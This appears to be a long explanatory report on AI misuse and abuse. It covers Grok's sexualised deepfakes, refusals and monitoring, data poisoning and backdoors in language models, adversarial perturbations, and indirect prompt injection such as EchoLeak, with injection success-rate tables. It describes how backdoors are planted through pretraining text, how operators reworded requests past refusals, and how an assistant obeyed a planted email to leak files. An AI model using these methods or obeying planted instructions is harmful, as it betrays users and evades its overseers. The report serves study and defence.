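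Grok's design did more than make existing misuse easier, because it put the tool directly under other people's photographs, required no skill and gave each result an audience. Fake sexual images were common before Grok, but Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for such material held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Vergnolle adds that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. This is a commentator's judgement about motive, but the design supports much of it.

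On 8 January, X first restricted image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. About a week later, it said Grok's account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still there. The EU has since banned AI "nudification" tools.

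By July, the question of who was responsible had reached the courts, in one case against a user and in another against the developer. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) reported that xAI had sued a South Carolina man for breaching its terms of service, alleging that he used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Labour MP Jess Asato had asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. The allegations against the man don't settle Asato's claim, since a user can misuse a product that its developer should have built differently.

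### What a model can tell from a request

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training a model to refuse deliberate misuse can't be the main defence against it, because the model usually lacks the information it would need to recognise misuse. Their central example is phishing, in which a swindler's email tricks somebody into opening a harmful page or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link, as a marketing email might. The harmful content is on the linked page, which the model doesn't have access to, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

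Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons, where most of a terrorist's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work, and about disinformation. They cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore get accurate summaries from a strictly honest model and add the misleading context afterwards. Training a model to be more suspicious would make it refuse many innocent people while still helping careful criminals. They conclude that most defences should be where the harm occurs, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

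Some content, however, is harmful in any context. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which a model can refuse to produce without any information about the person asking. They originally made another exception for intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether somebody has consented. They added that refusing to make any nudes is still worthwhile, because it inconveniences honest users far less than refusing to write any emails would.

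This applies to Grok, which could not determine whether the woman in a photograph had agreed. But refusing to undress any real person would have done little harm to honest users, and X announced something close to that rule within weeks. Lack of context is a much better excuse when a model is asked to write an email. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) similarly concludes that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

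A developer can also see patterns across requests and accounts that a model can't detect from one message. OpenAI found a cluster of accounts writing letters in which lawyers offered to recover lost money. Each letter looked innocent enough alone, but the accounts were writing for at least six law firms that appeared not to exist, and were also producing fake bar association cards. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that an account with hundreds of requests is far easier to judge than a single request, especially after an attack has supplied evidence of intent. They regard this as a defence outside the model, so it supports their position as much as it counters it.

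AI agents have changed the argument since 2024. In the phishing example the model only writes an email, whereas the Russian group's agents also set up the websites, ran commands on victims' machines and sorted the stolen mail. A model that does all this has information about much more of the crime. It may still lack the decisive fact, whether the network's owner gave permission, because companies pay security testers to break into their systems using many of the same commands. So what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about emails still holds for a good deal of hacking.

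### Safeguards, from the manual to the ban

No single measure would deal with both an employer who screens the wrong people and a spy who misuses a system deliberately. NIST's guidelines set developers seven objectives: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor use afterwards, and disclose these practices. The January 2025 text is a second draft. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, records no step after the consultation closed that March.

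The guidelines are voluntary. Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented on the first draft in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They proposed that developers of the most capable models should do the most, while others could adopt lighter versions.

The first safeguard customers see is a statement of the system's limits. The manual for the blood-test model should list the population the model was tested on, its error rates and the need for a second test. Including this information takes little work and would probably have helped the employer, who had no reason to want false alarms, but it has no effect on someone who intends harm.

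A usage policy makes access to an AI system conditional on staying within set limits. OpenAI's policies prohibit fraud, for instance, and Anthropic banned all 832 accounts in Guru and colleagues' study for breaking its rules on hacking. The rules did not prevent the misuse, but they gave Anthropic clear grounds for closing the accounts. NIST suggests that app stores and model-hosting websites adopt similar terms.

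Refusals are the first safeguard that can stop a malicious user while the misuse is happening. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests and may add a separate program that blocks them. Anthropic has added this kind of blocking to its most capable models to prevent activities such as developing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. NIST warns that these safeguards are often brittle because a reworded request can get past them.

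A model's refusal may not prevent the harm. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. In the Malaysian case, Claude refused several requests and identified one document as political defamation, but the operators negotiated blander wording and continued.

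Identity checks and tiered access help with requests that a refusal handles badly, because they supply some of the missing context. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets network defenders keep using the company's models for work that would look suspicious from a stranger. The company can then be stricter with everyone else without blocking the defenders' work.

Anthropic found no misuse of Claude Fable or its Mythos-class models in the cases it published in September, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another. That is encouraging but hard to interpret. In June, Guru and colleagues still contrasted Mythos Preview with "generally available models", so fewer people could misuse it. Ordinary registration is also a weak identity check. The Iranian operators, whose country Anthropic blocks, gained access using foreign phone numbers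 and software that disguised their location.

Monitoring is meant to catch the people who get through. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that does this work, says the company finds suspicious activity through automated tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the person was doing and, where they can, who it was. Detection takes time. The operators of the 70 news sites created most of their fake accounts in June and July 2025, and Anthropic noticed signs of coordination on 11 September.

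Nobody outside the companies can tell how much monitoring misses. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little to show whether monitoring worked. The later reports are much more detailed, but they can include only the people who were caught. Schuett and colleagues also asked NIST to explain how developers should monitor AI agents, which can do a great deal after a single instruction.

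When monitoring finds a serious violation, the developer usually closes the account and may warn other companies or the police. The largest figures come from xAI's complaint against the South Carolina man, quoted by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026) in *AI公司罕见起诉用户*. The company said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests. An arrest does more than a suspension to keep someone from returning. The numbers could reflect diligent enforcement, a product that attracted many offenders, or both.

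A banned user can often open another account. The person behind the false news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects further attempts, so it now looks for the operation's habits as well as the names it uses. Other users can switch to a competitor or run a model themselves. The Chinese campaign that ChatGPT refused to plan had at least hundreds of staff and ran AI models on its own computers, so foreign developers could not stop it from using those models by closing accounts.

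## Data poisoning: manipulation through what the model learns

Developers can close the accounts of users who misuse a model, but this does not stop data poisoning, because the attacker does not need an account. The attacker adds or alters a few of the examples the developer will collect. The developer then trains the model in the usual way, and the model learns what the attacker wanted along with everything else.

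### A problem inside a problem

Suppose an insurer wants a model that predicts the cost of a windscreen repair with a single number, w. It has 98 honest invoices that average £200, and its training procedure picks the w with the smallest total squared error, which is the average. A garage owner who wants the insurer to expect higher prices submits two false invoices for £2,000 each, the most the insurer's online form accepts, and w rises from £200 to £236. If the form's limit were £400, two false invoices at that limit would raise w only to £204.

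Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, describe poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. Slightly simplified, their formula is:

choose P from S to maximise A(w*)

where w* minimises over w: Σ L(f(x, w), y), summed over every example (x, y) in D and P

- D is the honest training data and P is the attacker's data.
- S is the range of poisoned data that the attacker could actually get into the training set. It limits both how many examples there are and how odd they can look.
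- f(x, w), L and y are the model's output, the error and the label, as in ordinary training.
- w* is the set of weights that training ends with.
- A(w*) measures how well those weights serve the attacker.

In the insurer's case, S is whatever the form accepts, and A is w* itself, because the garage owner wants the highest estimate possible. The insurer solves the inner problem without knowing about the outer one.

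The outer problem is much harder for large models, because the only sure way to find out what a given P will do is to train a model on it. Cinà and colleagues note that several methods that solve both problems directly need too much computation for large neural networks. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), another survey, treats the other known methods as shortcuts for solving the same problem.

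A developer can defend against poisoning by shrinking S, as the insurer would by rejecting invoices above £400, or by changing the inner problem so that a few examples have less influence. For example, if the insurer used the median invoice instead of the average, two absurd claims would hardly change the estimate.

### What the attacker wants from the model

Cinà and colleagues distinguish three kinds of poisoning, and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the same division in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. The kinds differ in what A rewards.

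| Kind of poisoning | What A rewards | What ordinary tests show |
|---|---|---|
| Degrading the model | Many errors on ordinary inputs | Poor results |
| Aimed at particular answers | Chosen errors on a few inputs, and few errors elsewhere | Good results, unless the tester happens to try those inputs |
| Backdoor | Chosen behaviour when a trigger is present, and few errors otherwise | Good results, unless the tester knows the trigger |

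Degrading a large language model takes a lot of poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text of which they had corrupted a known share. They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, a number that is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text, and found that it roughly followed a power law:

damage ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the corrupted share of the training text, and C and a are constants Halder and colleagues fitted to the results. They proved that a should be 2 under the usual smoothness assumptions, so halving the poison would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured value of a was not a whole number. They suspect this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. Both constants changed with model size and training length, so the results don't directly predict the damage to a commercial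 model. But Halder and colleagues needed larger shares of poison than researchers use to plant backdoors.

Poisoning aimed at particular answers leaves the rest of the model alone. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) gives the example of someone who publishes many free web pages claiming that lettuce cures cancer, hoping that a model will repeat this to people who ask about treatment. It also mentions an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of a dataset's tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to pass on harmful claims.

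A backdoor's trigger can be an everyday object. Cinà and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers poisoned face-recognition systems so that sunglasses or an earring set off the error.

Vassilev and colleagues list only a few documented cases of data poisoning outside the laboratory. They point out that the targets, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, all kept learning after their release from what the public sent them. Attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mislead its spam filter, so that later malicious emails would get through. Someone also submitted near-copies of one family of ransomware to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for viruses, to make it misclassify that family.

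### Poisoned data and poisoned models

A developer who collects poisoned data and trains a model on it could in principle have inspected the data first. If the developer instead builds on someone else's poisoned model, it receives only the weights, and the data used to train them may no longer exist.

Cinà and colleagues consider a company that lacks the computing power to train a model and pays another firm to do it. The company hands over its data, gets a model back and tests it on examples it held back. A degraded model would fail that test, so a dishonest trainer would plant a backdoor while keeping accuracy high. The customer would never learn what data the trainer had actually used. Strictly speaking, this is not abuse, because the trainer is a supplier with permission to set the weights, but the customer suffers the same harm.

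Developers can also spread poisoning without knowing it. If a developer trains a model on poisoned data and then publishes the model, everyone who adapts it starts with the poisoned weights.

Attackers can also poison a model through federated learning, in which many phones or hospitals train a shared model on their own data and send a central server only their changes to the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that a participant can send changes that contain a backdoor, but that the backdoor tends to fade unless the participant keeps taking part in the training.

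### Expired web domains

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that it was practical for outsiders to get material into the training data of large models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two routes Carlini's team studied, which were editing Wikipedia and buying web domains still linked from published datasets.

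Domains were a weak point of datasets that are only lists of web addresses. A page may be good when somebody compiles the list, but its domain registration can lapse before the next developer downloads the page.

These routes reach a limited part of the data. Graf and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. How much this protects developers depends on how much poisoned text an attacker needs. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens.

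### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested that assumption. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, so the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

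They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Souly and colleagues planted a harmless behaviour: a poisoned model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets. Researchers can measure gibberish as soon as a model has learned to predict text, whereas many other behaviours appear reliably only after further training. They gave each model the openings of held-out texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the writing had visibly broken down.

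The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Anthropic's charts show that 250 documents affected the 600-million-parameter model least, whereas the largest model should have been by far the hardest to poison if the percentage had been decisive. A plausible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would make up for the extra clean text in their training data.

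Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tests. In one, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to answer harmful questions only when the trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples in the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

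The study does not show that 250 web pages can corrupt a commercial chatbot. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, and Anthropic thinks attackers would find it harder to get material included than to produce enough of it. The researchers did not give the models that produced gibberish the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Extra clean training gradually weakened the German backdoor. The researchers also did not train models larger than 13 billion parameters, or plant complex behaviour during the first stage of training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same reservation, because making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it steal a user's data.

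### What experiments in 2026 added

Graf and colleagues studied how much planted text would get through. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in open training sets, and simulated comments on them. They multiplied the share of pages with a comment section, the share of comments that survived when software extracted the text, and the share that survived filtering:

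3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 200,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set, which is a lot of work for a person but not for a program. The true number of pages may be higher, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites and could not see how those sites protect against automated comments. They also tested advertisements, which failed because the archive does not save their text.

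They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included comments favouring one of two rival companies, such as Citroën over Renault. When these comments made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Training it on clean data to follow instructions cut the difference to less than three percentage points. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after this training, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

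Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text that was 0.1% poison, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to fetch and run a program from the attacker's website. Hu and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the agent gave the command at least once in 32 attempts.

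| Parameters | Trigger that can occur in a user's own request | Rare trigger that someone has to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer who checked only their abilities would have found nothing wrong.

Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that 250 poisoned documents aren't enough to teach a model every behaviour. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the largest model gave the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those documents were short, totalling about 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is rough because Hu and colleagues' backdoor also had to survive later training.

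It is not clear why larger models lost the effects of poisoning in one experiment and kept them in the other. Perhaps training a model to follow instructions changes its general opinions, including those about cars, but does not remove a response to a trigger that the clean examples never contain. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain such rare associations better. Both teams used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so neither trend establishes how those would respond to poisoning.

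### People who poison their own work

Some people poison data openly and think they are right to. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures before publishing them. The alterations are hard to see, but a model trained on enough of these pictures learns false associations, such as linking the word "dog" to pictures of cats. Nightshade's makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures so expensive that developers will prefer to pay for licences. Artists have few other ways to enforce a refusal, since scrapers can ignore a notice asking them to stay away.

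The Poison Fountain project appeared in January 2026. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), people involved in developing AI conceived it to weaken models and draw attention to their vulnerability. They ask website owners to link to pages of false or harmful information prepared for AI companies' scrapers to collect.

Anonymous commenters on the forum Hacker News disagreed about what the project was for. One saw it as a kind of copy protection, in which companies that pay get real data and companies that steal get poisoned data. Another replied that the site reads more like an attempt to push back against AI as a threat. A third said more careful scrapers would be welcome, because repeated scraping raises website owners' bandwidth bills.

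Poison Fountain may do less damage than its supporters hope. Its founders want to make models worse in general, but the 250-document result concerns a response to one trigger. Halder and colleagues tested something closer to the founders' aim, though without Poison Fountain's pages, and found that the damage depended on what share of the text was poisoned. Poison Fountain could still make choosing training data more expensive.

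Poisoning may also harm people who scraped nothing. A student who asks a poisoned model a question gets the wrong answer whether or not the developer deserved to be targeted. A developer who pays for licences can still pick up an altered picture that someone has copied to another site. Large companies can afford more filtering than universities or volunteers. Graf and colleagues warn that models in less common languages are especially vulnerable because there is less clean text to outweigh the poison.

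Poison Fountain is a case of abuse because its founders have no authority over the models and deliberately try to corrupt what the models learn, against the interests of both owners and users. Their fear of AI may be sincere, but even with a good motive, they are still outsiders trying to corrupt the system.

Nightshade is a harder case. An artist has every right to alter a picture and publish it, and the alteration does nothing until somebody trains a model on it. Whether developers have a right to take the picture is disputed, and if they don't, their interest in getting a clean copy doesn't count for much. But the artist has no authority over the model, and its users have a legitimate interest in getting a picture of a dog when they ask for one. So an artist who uses Nightshade to spoil a model commits abuse as defined here. The classification establishes what kind of act it is and where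 a developer should look for the cause, but not whether the artist is to blame. Someone who thinks unlicensed training is theft could accept the classification and still defend the artist.

### Defences and who can apply them

Cinà and colleagues name four things a defender may need: the training data, a separate set of clean examples, control over training, and access to the model's weights. A developer normally has all four. An owner who rents a model over the internet usually has, at most, some clean examples of its own.

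| Defence | Who can apply it |
|---|---|
| Checksums | The dataset's supplier publishes them, and the developer compares them |
| Provenance records | Suppliers and the developer, while they collect the data |
| Filtering and more robust training | The developer |
| Testing for triggers | The developer, or an owner who has the weights |
| Treating the model as an untrusted component | The owner, or a developer who builds an application on the model |

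Checksums can protect against changes made by the new owner of an expired domain. When the supplier compiles the dataset, it computes a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum, for each item. It publishes the hashes itself, so the domain's new owner can't replace them. A developer who later downloads an item computes the hash again and discards the item if the two differ. The defence fails if the page was already poisoned when the supplier computed the hash. It also makes the developer discard harmless pages that their owners have since corrected.

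Provenance records list where each item came from and when it was collected, so a developer can give less weight to doubtful sources. Graf and colleagues suggest treating readers' comments separately from the main text of a page, and comparing copies of the page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods for tracing a released model's misbehaviour back to particular training examples, whose source the developer could then look up in the records. But knowing the source doesn't guarantee that the data is honest, because a respected website can change owners or let anyone post comments.

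Website operators can also help by requiring commenters to log in or by limiting how fast they can post. Graf and colleagues found that 85.2% of the pages with comments used the publishing software WordPress, so better default settings in WordPress could protect much of the web. Operators gain less from these measures than AI developers do, although they have their own reasons to reduce spam.

Filtering means removing suspicious examples before training. One early method that Vassilev and colleagues describe adds examples to the training set one at a time and discards any that lower the model's accuracy. This can catch data meant to degrade a model, but it can miss backdoors because they don't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Other methods look for clusters of unusual examples and work better when there are more poisoned examples.

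Filtering is difficult because an attack needs so few documents. Suppose 250 are enough and a filter catches 90% of the poison. An attacker who gets 2,500 documents into the unfiltered data will still have about 250 left. A stricter filter would catch more, but if it wrongly removed even 0.1% of a billion legitimate documents, the developer would lose a million of them. Graf and colleagues also tested having another model rewrite the training text. Rewriting removed the gibberish poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived because they looked like normal prose.

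Some backdoors may not require any suspicious training documents. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) reproduces the summary of an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, when the first film came out, it adopted the first Terminator's murderous goals. The model had generalized to both the trigger and the behaviour from its training, so the researchers warn that filtering out suspicious data may not prevent such backdoors.

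A developer can also change the training, as the insurer would by using the median. In one method that Vassilev and colleagues mention, the developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and uses the majority vote of their outputs. With 50 parts, three poisoned documents can affect at most three of the 50 votes, so they can't change the result unless the vote is close. But each model is trained on only a fiftieth of the data, which is a serious drawback for a language model that needs as much text as possible.

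Some programs test a trained classifier for triggers by searching for a small pattern that makes it give the same wrong answer for almost any picture, which would be a sign of a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues caution that these programs generally assume a fixed pattern, so they are less likely to find a trigger such as sunglasses. Another approach is to train a second model to recognise poisoned models, but this requires thousands of practice models for it to learn from. Testers have to assume something about the attack, because otherwise a backdoor looks just like any other feature the model has learned from its data.

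*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists access to the model's internals and a small clean dataset as requirements for defences applied after training. An owner who has only a chat window can type in possible triggers, but there are far too many to try them all, so finding none can't prove that the model is safe. The usual tests also reveal little, as Hu and colleagues' agents show.

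The remaining defence is to treat the model as untrusted and limit what it can do if somebody has poisoned it. An owner can run an agent in an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, and have a person approve risky commands. Hu and colleagues consider this more practical than relying on clean data. Whatever the trigger, their agent has to issue a command before it can do damage, and a separate program can block the command. The same precautions help against text that an outsider plants for the model to read during use.

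Limiting permissions does not help when the harm is in the answer itself. If a poisoned model recommends one company's vaccine over another's, or a useless treatment for cancer, there is no command to block. The owner can have an expert check important answers, or compare them with answers from another developer's model, though both models may have learned from the same poisoned pages.

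## Adversarial inputs and hidden instructions: manipulation during use

An outsider who can't add anything to a model's training data can still manipulate the finished model through its inputs, without changing its weights. The outsider looks for an input that the model handles wrongly, or writes an instruction that the model will treat as its user's.

### How tiny changes add up

Suppose an email filter checks attached pictures for a known investment scam. It measures the brightness of a picture at 1,000 points, from 0 for black to 1 for white, multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results:

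score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

Every weight in the filter is either 0.05 or −0.05, and the filter blocks any picture that scores above zero. A swindler's picture scores 0.4, so the swindler changes each of its 1,000 points by 0.01, too little for anyone to notice, darkening the points with positive weights and lightening those with negative weights. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but together they lower it by 0.5, from 0.4 to −0.1, and the filter lets the picture through.

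Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.016. A filter that copes well with poor scans may therefore still fail against a swindler who knows its weights. If the swindler can change each point by at most ε, the worst they can do is:

largest change in score = ε · Σ|wᵢ|

This sum grows with the number of points. If the filter measured 100,000 points with weights of the same size, changes of 0.0001 would be enough.

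In a deep network, a point has no single weight, because the effect of darkening it depends on the other points. For very small changes, though, the network's output moves almost in a straight line, and an attacker can compute a slope g for each input number:

f(x + δ, w) ≈ f(x, w) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

Here δ is the small change to the input, and the slopes play the same role as the weights did in the filter. The attacker finds the slopes with the same kind of calculation that training uses, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. Because the slopes change as the picture changes, attackers usually take several small steps and recompute the slopes after each one.

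That calculation requires the model's weights. An attacker without them can submit many slightly different pictures and compare the model's answers, or use another model to build the altered picture and then try it on the target. The second method often works because models trained for similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues call this transferability.

### Altered road signs

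The best-known adversarial inputs are altered stop signs. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier they had trained identified it as a speed limit sign in most frames filmed from a moving car. The stickers were plainly visible because a camera in traffic could not distinguish a 1% change in brightness from shadows and reflections. A driver might still have mistaken them for graffiti. Vassilev and colleagues also mention altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

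Eykholt and colleagues used a laboratory classifier that judged one frame at a time. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on commercially sold cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but overall they succeeded much less often than the laboratory results had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign once they have detected it, so stickers meant to hide the sign have to work in nearly every frame. Some commercial systems are still vulnerable, but the 2018 result is poor evidence of how a few stickers would affect a car on the road today.

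### How planted text becomes an action

A language model also turns its input into numbers, but an outsider can't change a word by 1% and has to choose other words. Some attackers use a program to search for wordings that work, but attackers often don't need one. Developers train these models to follow instructions in ordinary language, so an outsider can write an instruction where the model will read it.

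The contractor's hidden line could do no more than distort a summary. An indirect prompt injection can do much more harm when the model is an agent with tools. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains how such an agent works:

1. A program around the model, called the wrapper, sends it the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that reads email and one that sends it.
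2. If the model needs a tool, it replies with a specially formatted request for that tool.
3. The wrapper runs the tool and gives the result to the model, without notifying the user.
4. The model and the wrapper repeat this until the model writes its final answer.

An outsider's text enters at step 3 as a tool result. It joins the same stream as the user's request, and the model may respond to it by requesting another tool. The wrapper receives a correctly formatted tool request, and nothing in the format shows whether the user or a stranger's email prompted it. The user may see only a normal final answer.

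Web developers largely solved SQL injection by sending the database its command separately from the visitor's text, so the database never treats that text as a command. Language models have no equally dependable way to separate instructions from other text. According to the blog Superalign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that, for this reason, developers may never fully solve prompt injection inside the model.

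The attacker also doesn't have to choose a victim. In its September 2026 system card, the safety document for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that follows the email's instructions. Anthropic considers an agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf.

### EchoLeak: from an email to leaked files

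In June 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and work files. According to the blog Hive Security, an attacker sends the employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. The employee doesn't open it or click on anything, and may not know it has arrived.

When Copilot later reads the mailbox to write a routine summary, it also reads the planted email. It follows the email's instructions, taking material from the employee's files in OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams and sending it to a server the attacker controls. According to Hive Security, this takes about forty seconds and involves no stolen password or malicious software on the employee's computer. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

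This was a demonstration, but against a product that companies were already using. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Hive Security calls it the first attack of its kind to need no action from the victim.

EchoLeak would have been abuse by an outsider, with no misuse by the employee. It depended on three conditions that are ordinary in an office: strangers could send email, the assistant could read confidential files, and data could leave the company's network. Removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the theft. A company can hardly refuse all email from strangers, but it can block an assistant that has just read such an email from sending files out.

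### What the measured rates mean

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan on an older Anthropic model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

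1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, probably because some tasks were much harder to attack than others.

The system card for Fable 5.1 gives rates for several kinds of work. For its mixed benchmark, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from public competitions because they worked on several models. For the coding and screen tests, Gray Swan built Shade, an automated attacker that learns from its failures.

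| Work the agent was doing | Who ran the test | Attempts allowed | Success without defences specific to injection | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | Gray Swan | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios, older Shade | Gray Swan | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, in 31 scenarios | 2.05%, in 18 scenarios |
| Coding, same scenarios, newer Shade | Gray Swan | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 scenarios | 12.80%, in 36 scenarios |
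| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Anthropic, using Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Anthropic | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 scenarios | 0% |

In the coding and screen tests, Anthropic's additional defence was a set of "probes", which check each tool result for planted instructions before the model acts on it. In the browsing test, Anthropic also used a program that blocks dangerous actions. All the tests included its ordinary filters for hacking and biology.

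The two coding rows differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan trained the newer version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The newer version succeeded six times as often and reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5 let through 2.68% of the older version's attempts, far fewer than Fable 5.1, but 90.93% of the newer version's, far more than Fable 5.1.

Anthropic regards the newer test as a stress test, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But attackers can spread their attempts across many companies, each of which may see only one.

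The browsing result is good but limited. Even if attacks could succeed in 2.7% of all similar scenarios, a sample of 110 would include none of those scenarios about one time in twenty. Anthropic had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is stronger evidence of how well Fable 5.1 with its safeguards resists existing attacks than of how well it would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

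A safeguard against misuse may have made abuse easier in the coding tests. When Anthropic's filter flags a request as possible dangerous hacking, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the older Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or on the 2,826 it answered itself with the newer Shade. Because the filter determines which requests are passed on, Fable 5.1 may have been left with easier ones, and the two models did equally well in the mixed benchmark. But Anthropic attributes the gap between Fable 5.1 and its more robust models on the older test almost entirely to this arrangement, and says it is working on how its filters interact.

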